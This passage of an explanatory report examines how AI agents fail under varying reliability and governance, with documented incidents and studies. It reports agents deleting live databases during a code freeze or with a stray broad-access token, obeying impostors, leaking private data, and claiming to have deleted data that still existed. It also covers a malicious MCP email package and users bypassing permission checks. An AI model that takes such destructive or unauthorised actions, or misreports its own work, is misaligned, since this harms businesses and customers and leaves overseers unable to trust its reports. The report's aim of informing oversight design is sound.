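A more obedient agent would have left the records alone that week, but its next mistake could still have damaged the live database. Separate test and live databases would have confined the same mistake to test data, but they wouldn't have enforced the freeze. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces one either.

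Much of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Masad confirmed the deletion, but that doesn't establish exactly what the agent was responding to.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate test environment, but that separation did not protect the live database. It ran in the coding tool Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

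The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a way to do so and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent sent one command, which deleted the live database within nine seconds. Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface the agent used carried out the deletion immediately.

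The volume's backups seemed to be gone too, so PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. A small company's error had disrupted many other businesses because they ran on its software.

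Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data, so press accounts based on it can overstate how much data was permanently lost. Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got everything back. Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API.

Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict tokens, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the agent had far more access than its task required, which is a failure of least privilege. The agent itself erred by guessing, and later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Cursor's written rules prohibited destructive steps unless the user asked for them, but rules in a prompt can't block a command.

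### How common such cases are

Similar deletions keep happening. In March 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site that hosts courses, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that Amazon's cloud service restored the data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of agents doing damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells AI security products, and its count doesn't show how often agents cause such damage.

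People also blame agents for things they didn't do. In October 2026, reports spread that an agent had deleted a whole season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, denied it (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*). TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but a deletion is weak evidence about agents until someone establishes who or what issued the command.

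### What *Agents of Chaos* found

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with few restrictions and watched what happened, whereas incident reports usually begin after the damage, when much of the evidence has gone. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, and they used email and the chat service Discord.

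Each agent had an owner but few controls. The agents had unrestricted access to the command line and no limits on their tools, and they could rewrite their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used them, some in good faith and some trying to make them fail. The paper presents eleven main cases, which fall into seven types of outcome.

| Outcome | Cases | What happened |
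|---|---|---|
| **Obeying the wrong person** | 3 | Agents carried out most requests from people who didn't own them, and one handed over 124 email records. An agent accepted an impostor as its owner, deleted its own files and reassigned administrator access. An agent followed an outsider's instructions to remove people from a chat server and try to shut down other agents. |
| **Disclosing private data** | 1 | An agent passed on emails containing a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank details and medical information. |
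| **Damaging or blocking a service** | 3 | An agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret. An email server stopped working, and the owner got no warning about the growing storage burden. An agent erased parts of its memory and stopped answering uninvolved users. |
| **Wasting resources** | 1 | Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days, and agents started background processes with no end point. |
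| **Spreading a false accusation** | 1 | An agent emailed a fabricated claim about a named person to its whole contact list. |
| **Interference by the provider** | 1 | The model provider's interface cut off answers on politically sensitive topics. |
| **Successful cooperation** | 1 | Two agents with different software worked out together how to download research papers. |

The nine-day exchange used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, so it cost little. The background processes were more serious because they would have kept running on the owner's server until someone noticed them.

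In both the email case and the Replit incident, the agent reported that data were gone when they still existed. The email agent said it had deleted the secret, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. An owner who relied on either report would have made the wrong decision, so an organisation needs logs that don't depend on the agent's own statements.

A study like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate rates, and they didn't record every unsuccessful attempt, so readers can't tell whether a weakness appears once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The paper also describes five further cases in which the agents resisted, including one where an agent refused more than 14 variations of a request.

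Seven of the eleven main cases involve one agent, Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, so the results can't support a comparison between the two models. The study also had no second group of agents with tighter permissions, so it doesn't measure how much damage better governance would have prevented. It is still useful evidence against sweeping assurances, because a single counterexample under realistic conditions disproves a vendor's promise that its agent obeys only its owner.

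### Shadow agents

An organisation can end up with an agent like these without deciding to, because staff can introduce shadow agents on their own. Suppose an employee in the retailer's customer-service team installs an agent on a work laptop to get through email faster. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenClaw installed on a personal machine can by default reach all the files, credentials and services there. The agent would therefore immediately gain much of the employee's access. The retailer's systems might record its actions as the employee's own, and the security team couldn't switch off an agent it didn't know about.

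A shadow agent may be reliable, since the employee may have chosen an excellent model, but nobody has tested it on the retailer's work, so the retailer has no grounds for rating its reliability as high. It also has no governance from the start, which is why OWASP treats shadow AI as a tier to eliminate rather than manage. An approved agent can end up in a similar state if its owner leaves or its permissions grow.

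Survey figures on hidden agents are easy to misread. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a majority of firms said a rogue agent had affected their business or customers, but approved agents can misbehave as easily as hidden ones. A survey cited by Cycode is more relevant. It found that 59% of organisations had confirmed or suspected shadow AI, but this figure doesn't separate the two groups. "Shadow AI" can also include an employee pasting text into a chatbot that can't act on the company's systems.

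Neither figure measures the share of organisations with shadow agents. To measure it, researchers would need to ask specifically about AI systems that can take actions, and separate confirmed cases from suspected ones. Ideally, they would also check the answers against login and network records, because managers can't report agents they don't know about. They should also name the survey's sponsor.

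### When this combination is acceptable

An unreliable agent with little supervision can be a sensible choice for a low-stakes experiment. Suppose an agent produces a usable prototype in 70% of attempts, and each attempt takes ten minutes. If failures are obvious and independent, a working prototype takes about 14 minutes on average (10 ÷ 0.7). Having a manager approve every step would take more time than the failures do. Even after losing its database, SaaStr recommended such tools for prototypes and non-critical applications, with strict guardrails.

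The Replit and PocketOS cases suggest conditions for such an experiment:

- The agent works on invented or disposable data, and no credential within its reach opens a live system.
- It can't send messages to outsiders, publish anything or move money.
- Spending has a hard cap. Lemkin ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days.
- A copy of anything worth keeping sits where the agent can't delete it, and someone has tested restoring it.
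- The people running the experiment bear the cost of failure, and nobody else relies on the results.

These conditions are a form of governance, but they are mostly set up once at the start, through sandboxing and backups. They replace the continuous work of approving actions and reading logs.

The conditions are easy to breach. Shapira and colleagues kept their agents on isolated machines, but one agent, Ash, had access to email and a public social network, and it published a post naming six researchers without their consent. SaaStr's project also began as a prototype, but it stopped being a low-stakes experiment when the team put real people's records into a database the agent could delete.

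## What goes wrong when an agent is reliable but poorly governed?

The unsupervised refund agent has no owner and no payment limit, but it makes only five mistakes a day. Few customers complain, so nobody has an obvious reason to check it. If a change to its model, its tools or the refund policy caused ten times as many mistakes, it would still close 1,000 cases a day.

Ordinary monitoring tends to miss this kind of change. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that recommends non-stop flights first for months, as instructed, but sometimes ignores the instruction after a quiet model update. No error message appears, and the problem lasts for weeks before someone traces the falling satisfaction scores to the update. Tools that watch only for errors and slow responses can't detect such problems, because the software runs normally even when the agent ignores an instruction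 or issues a wrong refund.

### How a good record leads to a failure

For the refund agent, the sequence might run as follows:

1. The retailer tests the agent with an employee approving every refund, and finds an error rate of 0.5%.
2. After some quiet months, the approvals seem like a waste of time and the retailer drops them.
3. Other teams hear about the agent and give it more work, such as cancelling subscriptions. Each new job brings new permissions.
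4. The engineer who ran the original tests leaves, and nobody else has the task of repeating them.
5. The model, a tool or the refund policy changes.
6. Managers go on quoting the 0.5% figure until a customer, a bank or an auditor finds the problem.

Each step can look reasonable to the people taking it. The second is authority creep. Nobody has measured how often the whole sequence occurs.

A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters, even if conditions stay the same. Suppose the agent has handled 100,000 refunds without a catastrophic error. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which is one catastrophe every 33 days at the retailer's volume. Once conditions change, even that bound may no longer hold.

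### Agent sprawl

These problems multiply when a company has many agents. *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) calls the spread of redundant, ungoverned and conflicting agents across a business "agent sprawl" and divides it into five patterns. The definitions below follow *AI Agent Sprawl Signs & Checklist to Manage Sprawl* (Arslan, 2026).

| Pattern | Definition | Example at the retailer |
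|---|---|---|
| **Functional duplication** | Different teams' agents do the same task | The online and store teams each run a refund agent |
| **Shadow agents** | Agents run outside IT governance, with no registration | An employee installs an email agent on a work laptop |
| **Orphaned agents** | Agents keep running after their purpose has expired | A holiday returns agent can still make payments in March |
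| **Permission creep** | Agents gather permissions beyond their original scope | The refund agent can now cancel subscriptions |
| **Unmonitored delegation** | Agents pass work along a chain without anyone tracking authorisation | The refund agent consults a delivery firm's agent, which consults another |

Apart from shadow agents, all of these patterns can begin with an approved agent that does its job well.

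**Permission creep** often starts when a company sets up an agent, because copying an employee's access is easier than working out what the agent needs. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 74% said agents often receive more access than necessary. The survey collected impressions rather than auditing permissions, and its sponsor, Aembit, sells access management for agents.

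Good performance can make excessive access more harmful. A healthcare professional quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) described an employee who is allowed to see patient records, creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't allowed to see them. The colleague can then get the records by asking the agent, and a more accurate agent leaks more of them.

An agent's permissions can also grow without anyone granting them. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies updates to tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each tool publishes a schema, a list of the inputs an agent can fill in. Suppose the retailer's payment tool accepts an order number and an amount, and an update adds an optional destination account. Every old request still works, so the update counts as compatible, but the agent can now choose where the money goes.

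Ameur and colleagues found 580 compatible schema changes across 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents. Of these changes, 412 widened the inputs an agent could give a tool, and at least 76 gave the agent a new or wider choice over something consequential, such as where to send data. Most of the 76 came from a handful of servers, so the result shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The researchers also surveyed eight products that run or scan such tools and found none that prompted for fresh approval when a tool's inputs widened, though they couldn't tell for two.

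Requiring new approval after every schema change would have meant 1,197 approvals in this sample. The paper's own rule, which requires it only when a change might widen the agent's choices, needed 645. A rule that requires it only when a change would break old requests needed 617, but would have let through, without new approval, all 412 changes that widened the agent's choices.

**Agents without owners** can work well for years, but nobody receives their warnings or updates them when policy changes. In Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), only 21% of 418 respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. The organisation uses the term "retirement debt" for the permissions and credentials that old agents keep. Companies take more care when they deploy agents. Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility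 Issue* (2026) reports that 68% review permissions and 59% clearly document each agent's purpose. The survey's sponsor, Token Security, sells tools for finding and controlling agents.

A simple model shows why retirement matters. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers an organisation of *N* employees in which each user of agents creates ρ unapproved agents or automations a month. The organisation retires a share δ of the stock each month. A fraction φ of the stock can create more, at a rate σ. Once everyone uses agents, the stock settles at

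ρ*N* / (δ − σφ).

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who each create an agent every two months on average, and 10% of agents are retired each month. The number of agents levels off at 5,000 if agents can't create others. If existing agents create new ones at a monthly rate (σφ) of 5%, it levels off at 10,000, and if σφ reaches 10%, it grows without limit. The model describes unapproved agents, but the same arithmetic applies to approved ones that nobody retires. These results depend on the assumed rates, which no company is known to have.

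**Duplicated agents** are common in companies whose business units have separate budgets and technology teams, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells services for managing agents. Duplication wastes money and can make two reliable agents disagree. If the retailer shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 and updates only the online team's agent, a customer with a 45-day-old order gets a refund in the store and a refusal online. Each agent follows its instructions, so testing them separately would not reveal the conflict.

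**Unmonitored delegation** can spread data or authority further than anyone intended, even when the agents cooperate perfectly. Suppose the refund agent sends a customer's name and address to a delivery firm's agent to confirm that a parcel went missing, and that agent passes them to a subcontractor's agent. The refund agent gets the correct answer, but the retailer never agreed to share the data with the subcontractor. *HDP* (2026), a proposal for recording chains of delegation, attributes the problem to authorisation systems built for people using software, which don't capture several handoffs in a row. A chain is also hard to reconstruct if a company can't tell who did what. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 professionals, 68% couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's.

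### What a simulation can establish

Acharya also proposes the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model to control sprawl. The model draws on the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and grades an organisation on five levels across twelve governance domains. To test it, Acharya simulated five business scenarios at each level, with 750 runs in total, or 30 per combination if evenly divided.

Compared with those at Level 1, simulated organisations at Levels 4 and 5 had 94.3% less sprawl on the model's index, 96.4% fewer risk incidents and a 32.6% higher rate of effective task completion. The differences between all levels were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), with averages more than two standard deviations apart.

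These numbers come from the simulation's assumptions, not any company's experience. A programmer who assumes each level halves the incident rate will find about 94% fewer incidents at Level 5 than at Level 1 (1 − 0.5⁴), whether or not governance has that effect anywhere. Statistical significance doesn't help, because it only rules out the random variation the programmer put in. Running the simulation more times would shrink the *p*-value without adding any information about real organisations.

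A simulation also can't reveal an effect that its author left out. For example, strict approval rules might drive employees to install shadow agents, or companies with few agents might find it easier to reach Level 5. The results are best read as predictions that someone could test by following real companies as they move up the levels.

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) criticise existing maturity models for measuring whether governance activities exist instead of whether they suit the problem. They tested their own model on public evidence rather than simulations, but all 35 deployments they scored fell into the lowest maturity band, so their evidence can't show whether more mature deployments fail less often either.

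### Unannounced changes to models and tools

A company that rents a model may not know when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers can update a model's weights, safety policies or serving infrastructure while customers keep using the same address. An Agent Reliability Profile lapses after a significant change of model, but the retailer won't know it has lapsed unless it learns of the change.

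Even a dated version name may not guarantee that a model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used GPT-4o as an evaluator. In May 2026 the effect under study appeared in all eight runs. When the researchers repeated the experiment in June with the same protocol and dated model version, the effect appeared in none of the eight. They consider a silent update the only plausible explanation. This is a single case and the provider hasn't confirmed an update, but a company that tested its agent in May could have been relying on an outdated result within weeks.

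Tools can change in the same way. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 MCP servers over several weeks. From day 22 onward, seven tools consistently behaved differently than they had at the start, although every server still reported its original version. It didn't determine whether the changes were harmful, and some may have been legitimate updates to the service behind the tool.

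*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that the public MCP registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions. The study compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had silently changed what they advertised. Many of these changes could be harmless, since even a rewritten description counts. More worryingly, 370 servers, about 4%, had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. The protocol would not notify users who had already installed them.

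### Consistently following an outdated instruction

An agent can also become wrong because its environment changes while it stays the same. Suppose the retailer shortens its return period to 30 days, but the refund agent still reads a page that allows 60. If 80 of its 1,000 daily requests fall between the two limits, it wrongly pays out $4,000 a day. Its outcome consistency is perfect, and so is its accuracy if the test cases use the old policy. A less consistent agent might have treated similar customers differently, which would have given someone a reason to check.

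In early 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week. Citing the Financial Times, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that internal documents attributed the incidents to the company's AI initiatives. Amazon disputes this, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that the cause was unrelated to AI. By its account, the tool inferred inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, an engineer followed the advice, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have.

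Amazon has an interest in that conclusion, but its account describes two failures of governance: an outdated source and a system that let one error spread. An engineer acted on the advice, so the incident wasn't a failure of an autonomous agent. However, an agent with permission to act on the same wiki page could have made the same error on its own.

### Attackers

Reliability tests usually sample ordinary requests, but an attacker looks for the rare request that the agent handles badly. Suppose one unusual kind of message causes the refund agent to pay an invalid refund, and honest customers send it once in 100,000 requests. The retailer would see this error once every hundred days. A fraudster who discovered this kind of message could send it 200 times in an afternoon and collect $10,000 at the average refund amount, or far more by requesting larger refunds, because this agent has no payment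 limit.

Common agent benchmarks do little to reveal poor governance. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) searched a collection of research for 103 benchmarks and flagged only 8 as covering authorisation, 11 as covering consequential actions and 3 as covering the security of an agent's memory. The counts are approximate because the flags were based on keywords. Some benchmarks test resistance to attack, but a company has to look for those results separately.

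### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025 someone published postmark-mcp, a tool that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark had no part in it. The security company Koi found that the publisher had copied Postmark's code and released it under the same name on npm, a public software registry. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every email to an outside address.

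The fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp all appeared within about two days, although Koi warned that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns harmful. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16, the first harmful one, to 17 September. A user who counted versions would have greatly overestimated how long anyone had tested the tool.

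The number of victims is unknown. Koi estimated that the tool leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on guesses that 20% of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails daily. ThaiCERT reports more than 1,643 downloads in total, but some of those copies may never have been used. The package was gone from npm by 25 September, though installed copies kept running until their users removed them.

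Suppose the refund agent had sent its confirmations through postmark-mcp and installed updates automatically. From 17 to 25 September, it would have leaked about 8,000 emails containing customers' names and orders to an extra recipient it had no way to see. The agent would still have passed a reliability test, because each customer would have received the right message and the tool would have reported success.

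Several checks on the tool would also have failed. The hidden address was in the tool's code, not among the inputs an agent fills in, so the change didn't appear in the tool's schema. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can't detect changes of this kind. The code that Snyk published from version 1.0.18 still reports its version to other software as 1.0.0, so a check of the server's reported version might also have missed the update.

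Controls that don't depend on the tool's past behavior would have worked better. If the retailer had fixed the package at version 1.0.15 and required someone to read the code before each upgrade, the reviewer would have had a single suspicious line to find. The retailer could also have sent its email through a gateway that accepts only the address on the customer's order, which would have blocked the copies even if the reviewer had missed the line.

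### When a good record justifies lighter governance

Governance costs money, and it prevents fewer errors when the agent is reliable. Suppose the retailer pays two employees a total of $400 a day to approve the refund agent's proposals. Even if they caught all five daily errors, they would save only $250, so requiring approval for every refund would cost more than the mistakes.

Too many controls can also make an agent less useful. In an experiment with 537 tasks, *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) compared full controls on every task with controls that depended on each task's risk. The risk-based system cost 58% less and completed 88.9% of tasks, compared with 85.2% under full controls. The share of high-risk operations that went ahead without review was about the same, at 0.5% and 0.6%. Full controls on simple tasks caused timeouts and needless interruptions. This is good evidence for matching controls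 to risk, but the experiment didn't test whether an agent with a good record needs fewer controls.

Telukunta and colleagues propose a more disciplined way to reward a good record, which is to tie an agent's autonomy to how much of its "error budget" remains, an idea borrowed from the engineering of large online services. The retailer might allow 300 wrong refunds a month, twice the number it expects, and bring back approvals if the agent exceeds that. A reliable agent then needs fewer approvals, but only while someone keeps counting the errors. *CAGE-1* (2026), another proposed framework, calls for more monitoring and evidence as agents gain freedom to act.

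Lighter governance is reasonable under three conditions:

- **The stakes are bounded.** Software limits the total the agent can lose. Without a payment limit, $250 a day is only the refund agent's average loss so far.
- **The setting is stable.** The model, tools, policy and type of request are the same as when the company tested the agent, and someone would notice if they changed.
- **The actions are reversible.** The company can find and undo a mistake before it does lasting harm.

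An agent that summarises internal meetings can meet all three. The unsupervised refund agent currently meets none, but the retailer could change that by capping daily payments, keeping the model and tools on fixed versions, and paying refunds as store credit that it can cancel. The retailer could then have an employee check 30 random refunds a day rather than approve every one. If the error rate jumped from 0.5% to 5%, the sample would contain at least one error on 79% of days, up from 14%, so the employee would probably notice within the week.

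## What goes wrong when an agent is unreliable but well governed?

The supervised refund agent gets 150 of its 1,000 daily requests wrong, but the retailer can still use it because an employee must approve each payment. Many companies begin with a supervised pilot because it lets them use an agent before it is dependable and make a first estimate of its error rate from the reviewers' corrections. The weakness is that safety depends on reviewers who must check a great deal of work, most of it correct.

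Coding assistants are the clearest success. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's default setting until August 2026, which was to ask before running a command or changing a file. Because programmers could refuse a command or throw away bad code, they could use an agent that often made mistakes. Anthropic found that the proportion of GitHub projects using coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025, and reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Better models must explain part of that growth, but review made the early versions usable.

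Software also suits this arrangement unusually well because, as Anthropic points out, people can test code, compare versions and review it before release. In law or medicine, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so supervising an agent saves less work.

### The cost of checking everything

Suppose the retailer improves the supervised agent until it gets only 5% of the 1,000 daily requests wrong, or 50 a day. Reviewing all 1,000 requests at two minutes each takes about 33 hours a day, the work of just over four full-time employees.

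If the reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 10 get through, compared with 30 if they catch 40%. Review costs about $833 a day at $25 an hour. Each error caught saves $50, for a total of $2,000 a day at the higher catch rate and $1,000 at the lower one. Below a catch rate of about 33%, review costs more than it saves.

Customers wait longer when there are too few reviewers to check the agent's work. If 1,000 requests arrive each day and each takes two minutes to check, two employees working eight hours each can check only 480. The other 520 join the queue, and after a five-day week 2,600 customers are waiting. The reviewers could clear the queue by spending less than a minute on each request, but they would probably miss more of the agent's mistakes.

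### When a sample works better

With only two employees, the retailer may do better by reviewing fewer requests carefully. Let *s* be the share of all errors that fall within the sample. Reviewing the sample catches more errors than reviewing everything if

*s* × (catch rate in the sample) > (catch rate when reviewing everything).

If careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the requests they review and hurried reviewers catch 40%, careful review of a sample catches more errors than hurried review of every request only if the sample contains more than half of the errors. The table is based on the assumption that the riskiest 480 requests contain 80% of the errors.

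| Review plan | Staff hours | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 requests, hurried | 16 | 20 | 30 |
| 480 random requests, careful | 16 | 19 | 31 |
| The riskiest 480 requests, careful | 16 | 32 | 18 |
| All 1,000 requests, careful | 33 | 40 | 10 |

Reviewing a random sample is no improvement, because the sample contains only 48% of the errors. The retailer needs a way to recognise risky requests, such as those involving a large payment, a foreign currency or an unusual complaint. The agent's confidence helps only if it is lower on the cases the agent gets wrong. If the retailer has 33 hours for careful review, checking everything still lets the fewest errors through.

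Careful review may also be impossible to sustain at high volume, however many hours the retailer pays for. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the review of 125 actions by a coding agent. In one version, the reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each one after that, down to a minimum of 20%. More of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action (57%) than when the reviewer checked only the 64% of actions that a model rated riskiest (42%).

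Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people. The simulation shows that reviewing less can be safer if reviewers tire in roughly this way. A company can't use it to determine how many reviews its own staff can handle.

### Approval fatigue

People who face too many approval requests, usually on top of other work, tend to stop reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal while also judging the agent's accuracy and safety and the possible consequences of each step.

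Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve.

Anthropic also tested reviewers' attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told what it was measuring. It replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If the retailer's reviewers caught 13.6% of errors, they would stop about seven of the 50 each day, saving $340 at a cost of $833.

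The testers weren't protecting their own code, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was making the automated check the default. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Reviewers did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who reviewed each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven. The tasks and participants differed from Anthropic's, but Yan's reviewers probably also did better because more than a third of the actions they saw went beyond the request, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

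Yan also let one group set rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

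Even an attentive reviewer may lack the necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users turned on automatic approval. In 31, they approved prompts that didn't make the effects clear, such as a request to run a setup script that could contain any code.

A reviewer may also lack information that lies outside the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes. A $50 refund can look correct until the reviewer learns that the customer has already received two refunds for the same order.

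### Staff who avoid the controls

Some users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. How closely practitioners checked an agent depended partly on time pressure and the task's importance, and repeated approval could reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. Software that turns ten hurried approvals into a permanent permission may therefore grant something the user never meant to allow.

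Staff may also switch to a shadow agent if the approved one is too slow, which is one reason Gartner warns against heavy controls on simple agents. If the retailer measured only the approved agent, it would see the queue shrink while some refunds went through an agent that nobody supervised.

### Automation complacency

Too many requests fatigue reviewers, and supervising a system that is usually right leads to automation complacency. A refund agent with a 5% error rate can cause both, because 19 of every 20 proposals need no correction.

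*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft. A company automates a task because a machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine. Experiments on vigilance had already shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a mostly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Asking refund reviewers to tick a box confirming that they read the policy would probably fail for the same reason.

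Bainbridge also observed that operators lose skills they don't use. If the refund agent handles all the easy cases, employees get less practice, but they must still take over when a case is difficult or the agent fails. The company may therefore need to spend more on training the people who supervise the agent as the automation improves.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a later experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people doing the task manually. Reviewers therefore may not be alert even when an agent is unreliable. Complacency also affects experts, so hiring experienced staff isn't enough to prevent it.

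Trust may not be the only cause. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports an experiment in which people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was. The experiment had only 16 participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect of reliability.

One response is to make errors more common by planting them, as in the test that accompanies the approval log. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the failure rate would make operators distrust the system. A retailer can reduce this risk by telling reviewers afterwards which errors it planted, so that they don't blame the agent for them.

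### Less approval without less oversight

Users who approve fewer actions may still be watching the agent just as closely. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which drew on millions of interactions, experienced users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval about twice as often as newer users, but also interrupted the agent nearly twice as often.

The two trends are compatible because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in. At the retailer, an employee watching a live list of refunds might notice five payments to the same address, a pattern that reviewers approving refunds one at a time could miss.

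The agent can also ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and did so more often than users interrupted it. Fewer human interventions don't necessarily mean worse results. Inside Anthropic, the average number per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

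None of this shows that users caught the important mistakes. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. On Anthropic's public API, which many companies' agents use, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

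Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. That is persuasive for code that sits in a test environment until someone releases it, but less so for an instant payment, which goes through before anyone can stop it. The retailer could make monitoring useful by holding refunds for an hour.

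### Twelve ways that interaction fails

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens between agents and people when things go wrong. The researchers searched two public incident collections, screened 950 candidates against their sources, and sorted the 695 incidents they kept into twelve failure modes across three stages.

To test the categories, two researchers independently classified 139 of the incidents. The last column gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

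| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Share of 695 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **During interaction** | Unclear role: users don't know it is an AI, or what role it has | 88 | 12.7% | 0.93 |
| | Unclear provenance: users can't tell where information came from | 224 | 32.2% | 0.92 |
| | Limited visibility: users can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 5.5% | 0.85 |
| | Insufficient control: users can't easily pause or constrain it | 81 | 11.7% | 0.85 |
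| | Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 37.6% | 0.89 |
| **When wrong** | Undetected failure: nobody notices before the error spreads | 152 | 21.9% | 0.80 |
| | No timely intervention: users see the problem too late to stop it | 60 | 8.6% | 0.91 |
| | Failed intervention or handoff: an attempt to take control doesn't work | 42 | 6.0% | 0.91 |
| | No effective repair: users can't undo or correct the harm | 42 | 6.0% | 0.79 |
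| **Over time** | Behavioural drift: the agent moves away from its intended role | 56 | 8.1% | 0.74 |
| | Overextended authority: old permissions carry over into new activities | 44 | 6.3% | 0.89 |
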